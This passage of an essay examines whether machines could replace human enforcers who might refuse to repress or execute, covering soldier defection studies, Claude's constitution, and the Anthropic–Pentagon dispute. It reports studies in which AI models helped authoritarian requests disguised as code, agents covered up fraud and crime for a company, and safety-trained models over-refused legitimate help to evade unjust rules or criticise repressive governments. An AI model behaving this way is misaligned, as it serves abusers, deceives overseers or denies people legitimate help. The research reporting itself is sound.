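A possible reason is that soldiers disobey in different ways. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025) separated these in *Disaggregating Defection* and found that nonviolent campaigns made soldiers more likely to shirk, criticise the government or withdraw their support, while desertion and changing sides were more likely in violent campaigns. Shirking is easy to overlook because nobody has to announce it. IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, describes armies that resist an order to use force by staying in barracks or avoiding direct clashes with civilians. A soldier can also drive slowly or aim high and later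 blame the traffic or his rifle, whereas an engineer would repair a machine that aimed high.

Critics have attacked the claim that peaceful campaigns do better than violent ones. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011) supported it with eight statistical models. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reran the models and found that nonviolence had no significant effect of its own in three of them. The book's table marked all three as highly significant because it tested nonviolence and the number of participants together, as a footnote explained.

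Dworschak also suspected that the data left out many peaceful failures. Deaths draw historians' attention to a failed insurgency, but they may never hear of a peaceful movement that failed early. He took a model covering 134 campaigns and added invented failures that resembled real ones. Adding one was usually enough to make the advantage of nonviolence statistically indistinguishable from zero. The model also controlled for the number of participants, which may understate that advantage, since attracting more people is supposed to be one of nonviolence's strengths. When he removed this control, the result was less sensitive to missing failures, though other factors that the model omitted could still explain it.

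In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) concluded that the book had misreported some results in ways that favoured its argument, and that other results did not hold after modest changes to the models. Chenoweth and Stephan posted an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026. In August they released a defence, listed on Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page, and described the evidence in its title as "surprisingly strong".

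Rulers could depend on their soldiers even if peaceful campaigns had no advantage over violent ones, so the critics don't refute that part of the argument. They do weaken the hope that a peaceful crowd will win the soldiers over. A list of famous campaigns will also make refusal look more common than it is, because it omits movements that collapsed before anyone wrote about them, in which the security forces probably obeyed.

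Large numbers of soldiers can also refuse to serve without stopping the rest. Defections in Myanmar did not end military rule, although DIIS's *Soldiers in Myanmar defect after the coup* reports that more than 3,000 soldiers have left the army since the February 2021 coup, risking their own lives and their families'.

### When people obeyed

Iran's government faced the kind of movement that Croissant and colleagues studied, and its forces obeyed orders. Protests over economic grievances began in late December 2025 and grew into a movement against the Islamic Republic, with huge rallies on 8 January 2026. Police and Revolutionary Guards shot protesters from streets and rooftops. The government had shut down nearly all internet access, and estimates of that month's death toll differ more than tenfold.

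The official death toll was 3,117. The authorities said that most of the dead were members of the security forces and bystanders killed by "rioters", according to Prothom Alo's *Rights group says confirmed Iran protest toll over 6,000*. Iran Human Rights' *Iran Protests Death Toll* (2026) documents at least 3,428 killings and warns that the real number was much higher. By late January, the US-based Human Rights Activists News Agency had counted at least 6,126 dead, according to Polskie Radio's *Reports put Iran protest death toll at thousands, possibly over 30,000* (2026). The agency was investigating more than 17,000 other possible deaths, according to AFP's *Rights group says confirmed Iran protest toll over 6,000* (2026). *IRN Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026* (2026) gives estimates of roughly 12,000 to 20,000 deaths by mid-January. The highest figure, more than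 36,500 for 8 and 9 January alone, came from Iran International, a television channel based abroad.

Some men may have refused or aimed high, but enough of them fired that Iran's rulers could kill thousands of people in a few days without needing machines. The bulletin describes much smaller protests from 11 to 13 January, and only one recorded between 14 and 28 January. Obedience doesn't guarantee that a government will survive, though. The Shah's army also used force against mass protests in 1978, and the monarchy still collapsed.

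*Ordinary Men* (1992), by the historian Christopher Browning, examines a case in which men could have refused to kill with little risk to themselves. Reserve Police Battalion 101 consisted of about 500 mostly middle-aged Germans, many from working-class Hamburg, whom the Nazi government sent to occupied Poland. On 13 July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, close to tears, told them to round up the Jews of the village of Józefów and shoot the women, children and old people. He then said that any of the older men who did not feel up to it could step out, and about a dozen did.

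Others asked to stop once the shooting had begun, or hid, or searched houses slowly. Browning estimates that between 10% and 20% of the men assigned to the firing squads got out of it. The rest kept shooting and killed at least 1,500 people that day. The men who dropped out suffered insults and unpleasant duties but no serious punishment, so fear of their officers can't explain why so few did. Browning attributes much of this to conformity, because a man who stepped out left a horrible job to his comrades. Another historian, Daniel Goldhagen, used many of the same records to argue that the men killed willingly because they hated Jews.

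Neither explanation is reassuring about human enforcers. If Browning is right, loyalty to the unit can keep a reluctant man shooting, and if Goldhagen is right, the men weren't reluctant. Their distress did lead commanders, after Józefów, to give more of the shooting to auxiliaries recruited from Soviet prisoners of war and to use the battalion more for clearing ghettos and loading trains to the Treblinka death camp. This spared the policemen some of the horror but didn't save their victims. By Browning's count, the battalion took part in the deaths of at least 83,000 Jews.

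Davidson suggests that soldiers restrain a ruler because they belong to the society they govern. If so, they will restrain him less when the victims are outsiders. Stephan and Chenoweth note that a movement may have less influence over its opponents when the two sides differ in language, religion or culture. A policeman sent to a foreign village, or to a minority he despises, has little reason to show restraint. If machines replaced such enforcers, a persecuted minority might lose little beyond the protection it got from those who shirked, although slow searches did sometimes let a family escape.

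### What developers want models to refuse

Soldiers rarely get written instructions on when to disobey, but some AI models do. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) explain why Anthropic instructs Claude not to help concentrate power illegitimately. They write that such attempts have traditionally needed "many hands", including soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens, and they want Claude to think of itself as one of those hands. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining it by a fair process, such as an election, or by fraud and coercion, whether courts and the press can still hold that person to account, and whether the person is acting openly.

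Under the constitution, Claude may refuse openly, as a conscientious objector would, but should not deceive or sabotage the people legitimately responsible for it, or resist their attempts to correct it or shut it down. It is meant to act like an army that stays in its barracks rather than one that joins the revolution. Anthropic sets this limit because a model willing to fight its overseers could do great harm if its judgement was wrong. The constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and the company also trains some specialised models that do not fully fit it.

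The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose instead, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user) should refuse to break important laws even when the user is the government. These laws would include core parts of constitutional and criminal law. If a president ordered such an agent to jail a judge without charge, it could refuse because the order was illegal, without needing a theory of legitimate power.

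Testing whether an agent obeys the law is also easier than testing whether it is good. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests agents with harmless user requests that they could fulfil by breaking European Union law. It compares each action with a list of legal requirements and checks whether giving the agent the text of the law makes it more likely to comply.

The proposal's weakness is that many repressive orders are legal where they are given, because the ruler also controls the legislature and the courts. A law-following agent could obstruct a president who was trying to break the constitution, but it would be much less useful against a dictator who had already replaced the constitution, and might even help him. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that models trained for safety routinely refuse to help people get around rules, including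 unjust rules and those imposed by an illegitimate authority. Such a model could refuse to help a woman evade an unjust travel ban while the government used another copy to enforce it.

### What models do when someone asks

The political scientist Andrew Hall tested whether AI models would help an authoritarian ruler. His paper, *The Dictatorship Eval*, reports that some refused when he asked directly, but all complied when he hid the request in code. *The Alignment Tax*, a Live in the Future blog post about a version of the test with 20 models, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 91% of requests and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused none.

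The higher score probably reflects a real improvement, but it may overstate how well a model would behave outside the test. Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, reports that Anthropic now uses the test both to train its models and to evaluate them. A model can learn to recognise the scenarios in a test without learning to recognise repression in general. Hall therefore wants to add more scenarios and more ways of disguising the requests, and to keep them secret until the models have taken the test.

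Even a model that usually refuses can do little to stop a patient user. If each new wording of a request had an independent 9% chance of getting through, ten wordings would give a 61% chance that at least one succeeded. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, since a model might refuse some requests however anyone worded them. But a colonel whom a general asked ten times to fire on a crowd would know what the general was planning, while a model that keeps no memory between conversations would have no record of the earlier requests.

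Live in the Future describes the results as a choice between smart models that won't work for a dictator and obedient ones that can barely write code. If so, a dictator would face the same choice between loyalty and competence that rulers have long faced with generals. But two models at opposite ends of a list are weak evidence for this tradeoff. A government that has a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can also train it further until it stops refusing.

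Tests of narrower tasks also found that models refused inconsistently. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and Neudert (2026) gave 17 models from eight companies requests based on more than 2,100 real attempts by authoritarian states to influence public opinion abroad. They worded the requests in four ways, and most of the models complied at least some of the time. Some invented details that made the result more harmful than the original claim, while others toned the claim down as they complied.

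An agent's place in an organisation may also affect what it refuses. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes AI agents that covered up fraud and violent crime when the company's interests conflicted with the law. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found that agents, like people, were more likely to comply with an unsafe request when the requester had a higher status than they did. The unsafe requests included asking for a dirty joke, which is very different from ordering a massacre, but the result still counts against the idea that a machine would be immune to the deference Browning described.

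The fourth premise, that machines will not refuse, is therefore false as a general statement about today's models. But their refusals can depend on which country a request concerns. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models requests that were identical except for the country. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse a political request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional country. They also refused more often when a request would help people organise, even for a peaceful pro-government rally. Chinese law requires AI companies to restrict content that threatens state power or social stability, but the experiment can't show that the law caused the refusals.

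The same tendency may affect models from elsewhere. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about online speech, asked ten widely used models for material criticising governments. Suzor reports in *An Export We Don't Want* that the models were more than twice as likely to refuse for five repressive governments, such as Saudi Arabia's, as for five more permissive ones, such as Japan's. A model's refusal can therefore hinder a ruler's critics, unlike a soldier's, which usually hinders the ruler.

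All these tests concern language models that write text or code, or do office tasks on a computer. They are relevant to propaganda and to stages such as finding people and choosing suspects. A gun that fires at any moving person inside a fence cannot take a constitution into account, and a government that wanted a machine to shoot protesters might prefer something that simple.

### The Pentagon and a supplier's limits

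A government can also object to a model that refuses. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports Anthropic's account that the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a policy written for government customers, then insisted that September on being able to use the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it dropped every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

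On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. In early March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them on Pentagon work. Anthropic says this has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

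Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled for the company under one of the laws, which concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The judge held that this law did not cover a supplier enforcing its contract terms in good faith, and also found that the government had violated Anthropic's freedom of speech.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one, because the second law is broader. That law covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt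 that the company's intentions were noble, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why".

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the court had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor. On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

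The Pentagon has a reasonable argument. Commanders need to know that their equipment will work, and many people would rather have an elected government than a private company decide which lawful operations an army can carry out. The dispute shows that a state may treat a machine's built-in refusal as a defect, even though an American soldier has a duty to refuse a clearly illegal order. It doesn't show that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for repression. Anthropic's limits also could not stop the Pentagon from giving up Claude and buying or building another system to do the same work.

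A ruler can find out in advance whether a machine will refuse to attack a crowd. He can test it privately in repeated simulations, and retrain or replace it if it refuses. He can't rehearse a massacre with his army without revealing his plans, and the officers might respond with a coup. Human enforcers often obey, but he can't be sure they will until he gives the order. Reliable tests of machines would remove that uncertainty, even if many of the models on the market refused to help him.

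## Whether an execution can be automated

An execution looks easier to automate than most other killings by a state because the prisoner is already in custody. A machine wouldn't have to find him or tell him apart from bystanders, and guards can strap him to a chair in a room built for the purpose. Yet the American military used fourteen volunteers on 5 December 2026 to execute Nidal Hasan, a former Army major who had murdered 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. It was the military's first execution since 1961. The U.S. Army's *Army Carries Out Lawful Sentence of Condemned Prisoner Nidal Hasan* (2026) lists four soldiers with live rounds, nine with blanks and one officer in charge. If none of the thirteen shooters knew which rifles were live, each could believe that they had probably fired a blank. Automation would have reduced the number of people involved, but the Army added people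 to spread the responsibility.

The shooting was also a small part of the work of executing Hasan. A court-martial sentenced him to death in 2013, the Supreme Court declined to hear his case in 2025, and President Trump approved the sentence in October 2026. On the day of the execution, the commandant of the military prison read out the charges and gave the order. Around 70 people watched, according to the Associated Press' *Firing squad executes former Army Maj. Nidal Hasan at Fort Hood* (2026).

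Any execution involves a similar series of tasks, and machines have taken over very few of them. The last task in the table arises when a court issues a stay, an order that postpones the execution.

| Task | What machines do | Main obstacle to their doing more |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing the warrant | Paperwork | The state wants a named official to give the order |
| Escorting and restraining the prisoner | Very little | He may resist |
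| Preparing the method | Very little | Someone has to find a vein or load the rifles |
| Killing him | A machine has given the injections in Missouri | People have to stand by in case it fails |
| Confirming death | A heart monitor supplies evidence | An official has to pronounce him dead |
| Stopping for a stay | Very little | Officials have to receive the court's order and act on it |

Automation might help a prisoner most by stopping an execution. In 2022 guards in Alabama strapped Kenneth Smith down for a lethal injection, and two minutes later a court issued a stay. According to Denno's *Why Are Executions Becoming Crueler?*, they left him strapped there for two hours without telling him about the stay or letting him speak to his lawyer. After the stay ended, staff tried for another two hours to insert the intravenous lines and failed. A device that worked only while it had the court's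 permission could prevent an execution during a stay, even if nobody answered the phone. But it would not have made anyone unstrap Smith or tell him what was happening.

### The machine that Missouri bought

In the late 1980s Fred Leuchter, who designed and sold execution equipment, supplied Missouri with a machine for lethal injections. *Death by Lethal Injection* (Leuchter 1988) explains that two operators pressed their buttons together and a circuit chose at random which button would work, with an even chance for each. The machine then gave the injections on a timer. The circuit kept no record of its choice, so no inquest could later find out whose button had worked.

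This protection depended on the electronics. Leuchter added two backup systems in case the electronics failed. When those were used, staff decided in advance which operator would have control, so whoever set up the machine could know who had killed the prisoner.

The machine automated only the injection, and people made every decision about the prisoner. Others had already strapped him down, placed the intravenous line and prepared the syringes, and two operators chose when to begin. The operators did not have to push the syringes themselves, and neither could be certain of having given the injection.

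States later went back to injecting by hand, for reasons that are unclear. Leuchter's reputation may have played a part, since it emerged in 1990 that he had no formal engineering qualifications, and he was notorious for denying the Holocaust. The machine's more basic weakness was that it automated the easiest part of the job. Many of the worst failures of lethal injection happen earlier, while staff are looking for a vein. In Ohio in 2009, three staff members spent two hours inserting needles into Romell Broom 18 times before giving up, according to Axadle's *How U.S. states carry out executions, from lethal injections to firing squads*.

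Other failures can be corrected only if someone notices an unexpected problem. A commentary published with Leuchter's manual describes the execution of Emmitt Foster in Missouri in 1995, when the drugs stopped circulating. The coroner went into the chamber, saw that the straps were too tight and had staff loosen them. A timer can't find and fix such a problem, but a robot that could find veins and recognise a tight strap might. It would need much of a nurse's skill, and a state that could obtain one would be automating a different task from the one Leuchter automated.

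### Idaho's search for a remote-operated firing squad

Execution by firing squad doesn't require access to a vein. After Idaho failed to execute a prisoner by injection in 2024, its legislature made the firing squad the state's main method from July 2026, which no other state has done. Governor Brad Little had said that executions should minimise stress on prison staff, and the prison department hoped a machine would do this. The Idaho Statesman's *Idaho plans for firing squad executions* (2025) quotes a spokesperson saying that a remote-operated system would allow executions "with minimal involvement from our staff".

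Bruce Skaug, the legislator who sponsored the bill, worried that the button might fail on the day, and understood that a squad with ordinary rifles would stand by in case it did. This precaution would have defeated much of the button's purpose, because the state would still have had to recruit and train shooters and bring them to the prison, where they would have waited to learn whether they had to kill someone.

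In April, *Idaho's New Firing Squad Prepares to Fire* (Irving, 2026) still described the state as looking to automate the shooting. But that spring the department admitted that its efforts had failed so far. It planned to have a "manual process" ready by July and to keep exploring remote-operated systems, according to *Idaho eyes restart of death row executions as firing squad draws near* (Fixler). The technology is unlikely to be the obstacle, since soldiers already fire guns by remote control at moving enemies, and the prisoner in Idaho would have been strapped to a chair about ten yards away.

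Idaho's protocol, published in June 2026, relies on police officers instead. Fixler's *Idaho to rely on law enforcement volunteers for firing squad executions* describes a team of three shooters, two alternates and a leader, all certified as police officers for at least three years. Only two officials may know their names. A medical team leader watches a heart monitor after the shots, the prison director can order a second volley, and a coroner pronounces the prisoner dead. Bryan Lovell, the president of Idaho's police union, rejected the idea that police are better suited to this than prison guards. He said that officers train to use deadly force against a danger and that a planned execution is the opposite of that.

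Anyone on the team can withdraw at any time, according to KIVI-TV's *Idaho details how firing squad executions will work under new state policy*. With alternates available, one refusal is unlikely to stop an execution, but if enough officers refused, the state would have to use lethal injection instead. The law allows for this by having the prison director certify, within five days of a death warrant, whether a firing squad is available. In October 2026 the department released photographs of the finished chamber, which KIVI-TV published in *Idaho Department of Correction reveals execution chamber photos*, but the remote-operated system had still not appeared.

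Even if Idaho had obtained one, a person would have pressed the button. The state mainly wanted to make the execution easier on that person, so it matters whether distance from the trigger helps.

### What executions do to the people who carry them out

The Death Penalty Information Center's *Law Review Article Considers the Human Cost of Execution Work* summarises accounts from execution staff collected by the law professor Alexandra Klein. One former warden reportedly scrubbed himself in the shower after executions to feel less dirty, and another prayed for forgiveness each time. Some staff resigned. The researcher Rachel MacNair reviewed similar accounts and found symptoms of post-traumatic stress, and of a related condition that she thinks comes from having harmed someone, though she accepts that more research is needed. People who suffered are more likely to talk about executions in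 public, so these accounts can't show how common such harm is.

They are more useful for judging what a button would change. John Hurlbert used a switch to carry out about 120 electrocutions in New York in the early twentieth century, and reportedly had what would now count as a nervous breakdown. Justin Jones, a former head of Oklahoma's prisons, gave the order at 27 executions without touching the prisoner. He said they haunted him and that he tried to forget the dead men's names. Klein concludes that dividing up the work doesn't remove its psychological effects. A remote-operated rifle would put its operator in much the same position as Hurlbert.

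Staff can also protect themselves by changing how they think about the killing. In *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process* (2005), Michael Osofsky, Albert Bandura and Philip Zimbardo studied moral disengagement, the ways in which people excuse themselves from their own moral standards, among prison staff in three southern American states. They compared members of execution teams, staff who comforted the prisoner and the families, and guards who took no part in executions. The executioners were the most inclined to justify the killing, disclaim personal responsibility and dehumanise the prisoner. The staff who gave comfort rejected such excuses more firmly than even the uninvolved guards.

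This kind of comparison can't show whether killing changed the executioners or whether people who already thought this way were more willing to join. Either way, the finding is a reason to doubt that an executioner will act as a last check on the state, since someone who does not feel responsible and thinks of the prisoner as less than human is unlikely to refuse. The study also suggests that a prison can separate killing from comforting, since different staff did the two jobs and thought about them differently.

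Some officials turn against executions, but usually after they have left the job. According to Hands Off Cain's *Former prison warden urges corrections workers to not participate in executions*, the last three heads of Ohio's prison department oversaw 56 executions between them, and all three later campaigned against the practice. A machine that carried out executions would not later speak out against them, though a person would still run the department.

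### Lethal autonomous mechanisms

A government could use this evidence to argue for automating executions. In *Execution by Lethal Autonomous Mechanism*, Abumusab, Sirbu and Floridi (2025) examine how that might happen. They use the title's term for an AI system that would carry out a death sentence, and see it as an extension of autonomous weapons. They oppose such machines, but think supporters of the death penalty could use them to answer two common objections to it.

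One objection to executions is that they harm prison staff. A machine would spare guards from doing the killing. Another objection is that lethal injection makes killing look like medicine and draws doctors and nurses into it. The American Medical Association and the World Medical Association both hold that taking part violates medical ethics, but a prison that relies on untrained staff is more likely to botch the injection. A machine that could give the injection competently would let the prison do without medical staff.

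When opponents of the death penalty argue about how states should execute people, they seem to presume that there is an acceptable way to do it, as Lain (2026) notes in *Lethal Injection Then and Now*. Klein's proposal that courts count the harm to staff when they decide whether a punishment is cruel has a similar problem. If courts agreed, a state could respond by ending executions, as she might hope, or by carrying them out without staff.

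Removing them would be harder than the objection implies. Even if an AI system found the vein, gave the injection and recognised when the prisoner was dead, guards would still have to bring him to the chamber and hold him still, and someone like Jones would still give the order. They would all know what they had helped to do. The machine would help most with the medical objection, but Idaho's rifles already resolve most of it without AI, though a medical team leader still watches the heart monitor.

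Abumusab and colleagues make two arguments of their own against automating executions. The first is that some of the burden on prison staff would move to the AI developers and software engineers whose work made the killing possible, rather than disappear. Ethical scrutiny would also move from the medical profession to the technology companies and their partners.

This seems right about responsibility but less convincing about distress. The people in Klein's accounts knew the prisoner's name and the hour of his death, and most were in the building. An engineer might know neither, and Roger Berkowitz may be right that technicians can justify their work to themselves more easily than killers can. Studies of executioners can't establish how engineers would react. If engineers suffered less than executioners do, a supporter of the machines could count that as an improvement, just as Riesen would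 rather spread guilt thinly over many people.

The argument is stronger for people who never agreed to take part. Idaho's shooters volunteer and can change their minds. But an execution machine might use a vision model built for hospitals or warehouses. Its developers would have no chance to withdraw, and might learn only from the news that they had helped kill someone. Oklahoma assigns execution duty to prison staff as part of the job, which leaves them little choice, but they at least know beforehand.

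Abumusab and colleagues' second argument is that a machine would take away the prisoner's last human company. Guards can talk with him during his final hours and comfort him at the end, which Abumusab and colleagues think preserves some dignity in a dehumanising process. This argument differs from the one that only a person may decide whether someone should die, because it concerns how the prison treats him after that decision.

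Human company can also be cruel. In Alabama, a team of around a dozen guards carries out executions, and its leader is sometimes the last person to touch the prisoner. Gill and Moritz-Rabson report in *Alabama's Executions Are Done by Guards With Violent Histories* that officials gave him the job after a prisoner accused him of smashing the man's head through a window. Kenneth Smith had people around him during the two hours when nobody told him his execution had been stayed. Guards' friendliness can also serve the prison, because a prisoner who trusts them is more likely to walk to the chamber without a struggle.

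A prison could also automate the killing and still let someone stay with the prisoner. When Alabama executed Anthony Boyd with nitrogen gas in 2025, his spiritual adviser attended, and later told reporters that Boyd had seemed conscious for at least 19 minutes. A chaplain could sit with a prisoner even if a machine started the gas. Whether the prisoner had company would depend on the prison's rules, and a law that allowed automated executions could require it.

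Prisons, though, provide much of this company because they need the guards for other reasons. A prison that no longer needed them might not pay them to talk to prisoners. Prisoners could also lose this company long before the execution if machines took over the daily work of death row. In 2024, 72 corrections officers asked Missouri's governor to spare Brian Dorsey, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Hidden Casualties*. They wrote that they believed in law and order but did not think death was the right punishment for him. The governor ignored them and Missouri executed Dorsey, but he could have listened, and the officers would not have written to him if none of them had known Dorsey.

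### Too few executions to save much labour

California's prison fences saved money because they replaced guards who watched from towers around the clock, but an executioner works very little. The United States carried out 47 executions in 2025, 39 of them by injection. In October 2026, the next execution was expected to be that year's thirtieth, according to the Associated Press' *Texas set to execute man for fatally shooting a convenience store clerk* (2026). If each of the 47 executions in 2025 occupied 20 people for five working days, including rehearsals, the total would be 4,700 days of work, or about 20 full-time jobs nationwide. A machine that did only the killing would save a small part of this work.

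More than half of the executions by that October had taken place in Florida, so a manufacturer would have one customer that used its machine often and several that might not use theirs for years. Idaho, which has not executed anyone since 2012, spent over $1.2 million on its new execution chamber. It has eight people on death row, so even if it executes all of them, the chamber will have cost more than $150,000 per execution.

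Florida has also sped up executions without automating them. It executed 19 people in 2025, a state record for the modern era, and two men about five hours apart on 28 July 2026, according to FOX 13's *DeSantis signs death warrant for inmate featured in Netflix series*. Courts and appeals take far longer than the execution itself. A faster firing squad would not have shortened the more than thirteen years Hasan waited between his sentence and his death.

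Strain on staff can limit the pace of executions, and automation could help more with this problem. In 2024 Oklahoma officials asked the state's high court to let them leave 90 days between executions instead of 60, citing "lasting trauma" among corrections officers. One judge, Gary Lumpkin, told them that staff needed to "suck it up". Officials who take the trauma seriously might want a machine, but they can also schedule fewer executions, and officials who agree with Lumpkin have little reason to automate.

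Some governments elsewhere execute more people. Saudi Arabia executed 345 in 2024, almost one a day, according to Reprieve's *Horrifying details of Saudi execution spree* (2025), but even that is little work for a state. The labour saved by automation would become important only if a government wanted to kill on a far larger scale, as Stalin's did. Such a government would probably not provide a warrant, an execution chamber and a spiritual adviser for each victim, so the killing it automated would look more like a massacre than an execution.

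### Failures, lawsuits and suppliers

A machine might well shoot more accurately than people do. According to an anti-death-penalty campaigner who cited the autopsy, South Carolina's firing squad missed Mikal Mahdi's heart in 2025, so he took longer to die. Denno mentions arguments that the shooters may have missed on purpose, and warns that executioners are not free of the desire for retribution. That desire would not affect the shot from a rifle clamped in place and aimed at a man who can't move.

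But greater accuracy would not let a state dismiss its shooters. If a machine failed once in a hundred executions, the United States would see about one failure every two years at the 2025 rate. Officials couldn't know in advance which execution would fail, so they would need a trained squad at every one or have to accept sending a prisoner back to their cell. States dislike sending prisoners back. Broom and Smith both survived their injections, and in 2026 Tennessee failed to execute Christa Pike, who was soon awake and talking in hospital. Each case brought new attention to how states carry out executions.

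Prisoners' lawyers would challenge any new method and want to know how the machine worked. Idaho is already under a court order that bars executions until reporters can see more of its lethal injection process, though the state has appealed. Witnesses at a firing squad can see whether the shooters hit the target, but they would learn little from watching a machine about why its software acted as it did. If a state had to disclose the code, test records and previous faults, the lawyers would have many grounds for a challenge.

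Litigation also gives states a reason to experiment. Denno argues that states have usually changed methods because someone challenged the old one in court, whatever they said about humaneness. When injection and electrocution are unavailable, Florida's law now allows any method that courts have not found unconstitutional, and she thinks this could let the state try something completely untested. If courts made ordinary executions difficult enough, some legislators might see an automated method as a solution, as Alabama's legislators saw nitrogen.

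The state would also have to find a company willing to build the system. According to Reprieve, all the approved manufacturers of lethal injection drugs oppose their use in executions. Difficulty in obtaining the drugs helped to keep South Carolina, Utah and Indiana from executing anyone for more than a decade, but all three have since resumed, so refusal by suppliers delayed executions without ending them. An AI company would have similar reasons to refuse, since its customers include hospitals, schools and foreign governments that might not want to buy from a company involved in executions. Even designing the room can draw protests, as it did in March 2026 outside the Boise engineering firm that had the contract for Idaho's new execution chamber.

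Suppliers would struggle to keep a simple remote trigger from a determined state. Idaho bought its rifles for less than $5,000 each, and a prison workshop might be able to attach a motor to one. Suppliers have far more power to withhold an AI system that can find a vein or judge whether someone is still conscious, because few companies could build one and a state couldn't easily check that a copy made without their help worked.

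## How far surveillance and the choice of targets have been automated

Automating executions would save little labour, but watching a population takes an enormous amount. Machines already do much of this work and some of the work of choosing whom to act against.

### From a camera to an alert

Iran's enforcement of the compulsory headscarf, or hijab, shows how a machine's record of a person can lead to action against her. Suppose a woman drives through Tehran with her hair uncovered. The chain from the street to the penalty has up to five links:

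1. Capture. A traffic camera films her, or someone reports the car through a government-backed app called Nazer. Without these, an officer would have to be on that street to see her.
2. Matching. The number plate leads to the car's registered owner. An officer would otherwise have to stop the car and ask for papers.
3. Joining databases. The owner's record leads to a national identity number, and from there to a phone. Officials working on paper would have to request each file from the office that kept it.
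4. Scoring. Software decides whether the person deserves attention. Here a report of uncovered hair is enough, but other systems combine many details into a score, which replaces some of a detective's judgement.
5. Alert. The owner gets a warning by text message, or a fine. In other systems the alert goes to an officer, who may or may not check it before acting.

Iran has done most of this without advanced AI. Biometric Update's *Iran marries surveillance infrastructure, national ID to control population* summarises research by the analysis group Raaznet, which found that the police's 2025 hijab campaign relied on number plates and government registers instead of face scans. One of the registers, Shahkar, links every SIM card to a national identity number. Once a government has made people register their phones, joining the databases takes only ordinary software. The method's obvious weakness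 is that a number plate identifies only the car, so if a woman had borrowed it, the warning would go to its owner.

Face recognition avoids that mistake, and Iran has started to use it. According to Voice of America, a United Nations report described drones checking for headscarves in Tehran and southern Iran, and face-recognition software at the entrance to a Tehran university (quoted in Makhmudov, Watanabe and Walker, *Iran and Tyranny*, 2026).

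Language models can do similar work on posts and private messages. Suppose the police in a city of a million people collect ten messages a day from each resident. If an officer could read 5,000 messages a day, reading them all would take 2,000 officers. A language model could read them first and pass on only those that seemed to be about a planned protest, though many of these would be false alarms. It could also recognise a complaint that never used a forbidden word, which a keyword search would miss.

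### Police systems in democracies and dictatorships

Governments of every kind have built parts of this chain. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces six systems from the original idea through purchase, testing and oversight to current use. It examines which features help a government to act in an authoritarian way, and whether those features differ between democracies and autocracies.

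The Moscow metro's facial recognition system, Sfera, began as a way for passengers to pay. By 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Some residents who had protested also reported that police arrested them shortly before large public holidays, when nobody had planned a demonstration. Russian law restricts what organisations can do with biometric data, but exempts the police and intelligence services.

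In Xinjiang, the cameras that feed the Integrated Joint Operations Platform include advanced AI software meant to recognise Uyghurs by their appearance. The government also automated the choice of suspects, but decisions to detain people followed simple rules, much like a checklist, rather than a trained model's predictions. Sania and colleagues conclude that AI doesn't have to be very capable to help an authoritarian government.

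The American company Flock Safety has number-plate cameras in more than 6,000 cities. Many of its customers are businesses and homeowners' associations, which own the data their cameras collect. Informal sharing of this data has let federal agencies get around state laws on number-plate records. Police officers must give a reason whenever they search Flock's data, but the reason is often too vague for an auditor to tell whether the search was proper.

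Sania and colleagues found similar weaknesses in democracies and autocracies, including safeguards that users could ignore and administrative records that the police could put to new uses. This is useful evidence that democracies build such systems too, but six cases can't show how common the weaknesses are. The researchers also looked only for features that help authoritarian government and left those that restrain it for later work.

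The type of government still seems to affect what happens to these systems later, although democratic oversight doesn't reliably stop them. Amsterdam tested a program called SlimmeCheck to detect welfare fraud, found that it was more likely to wrongly flag people who weren't Dutch citizens, and dismantled it after a series of audits. Moscow and Xinjiang kept expanding their systems, but so did Flock and the British police. Thirteen British forces use vans with live face recognition.

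Police can now send cameras to a scene by drone. By February 2026, more than 1,000 American police agencies had waivers for drones that fly without a pilot on the scene, and police have flown drones over protests in Los Angeles. A drone can show police what is happening without a patrol having to go there, or follow a march down a street that has no cameras, but officers still have to go in person to arrest a marcher.

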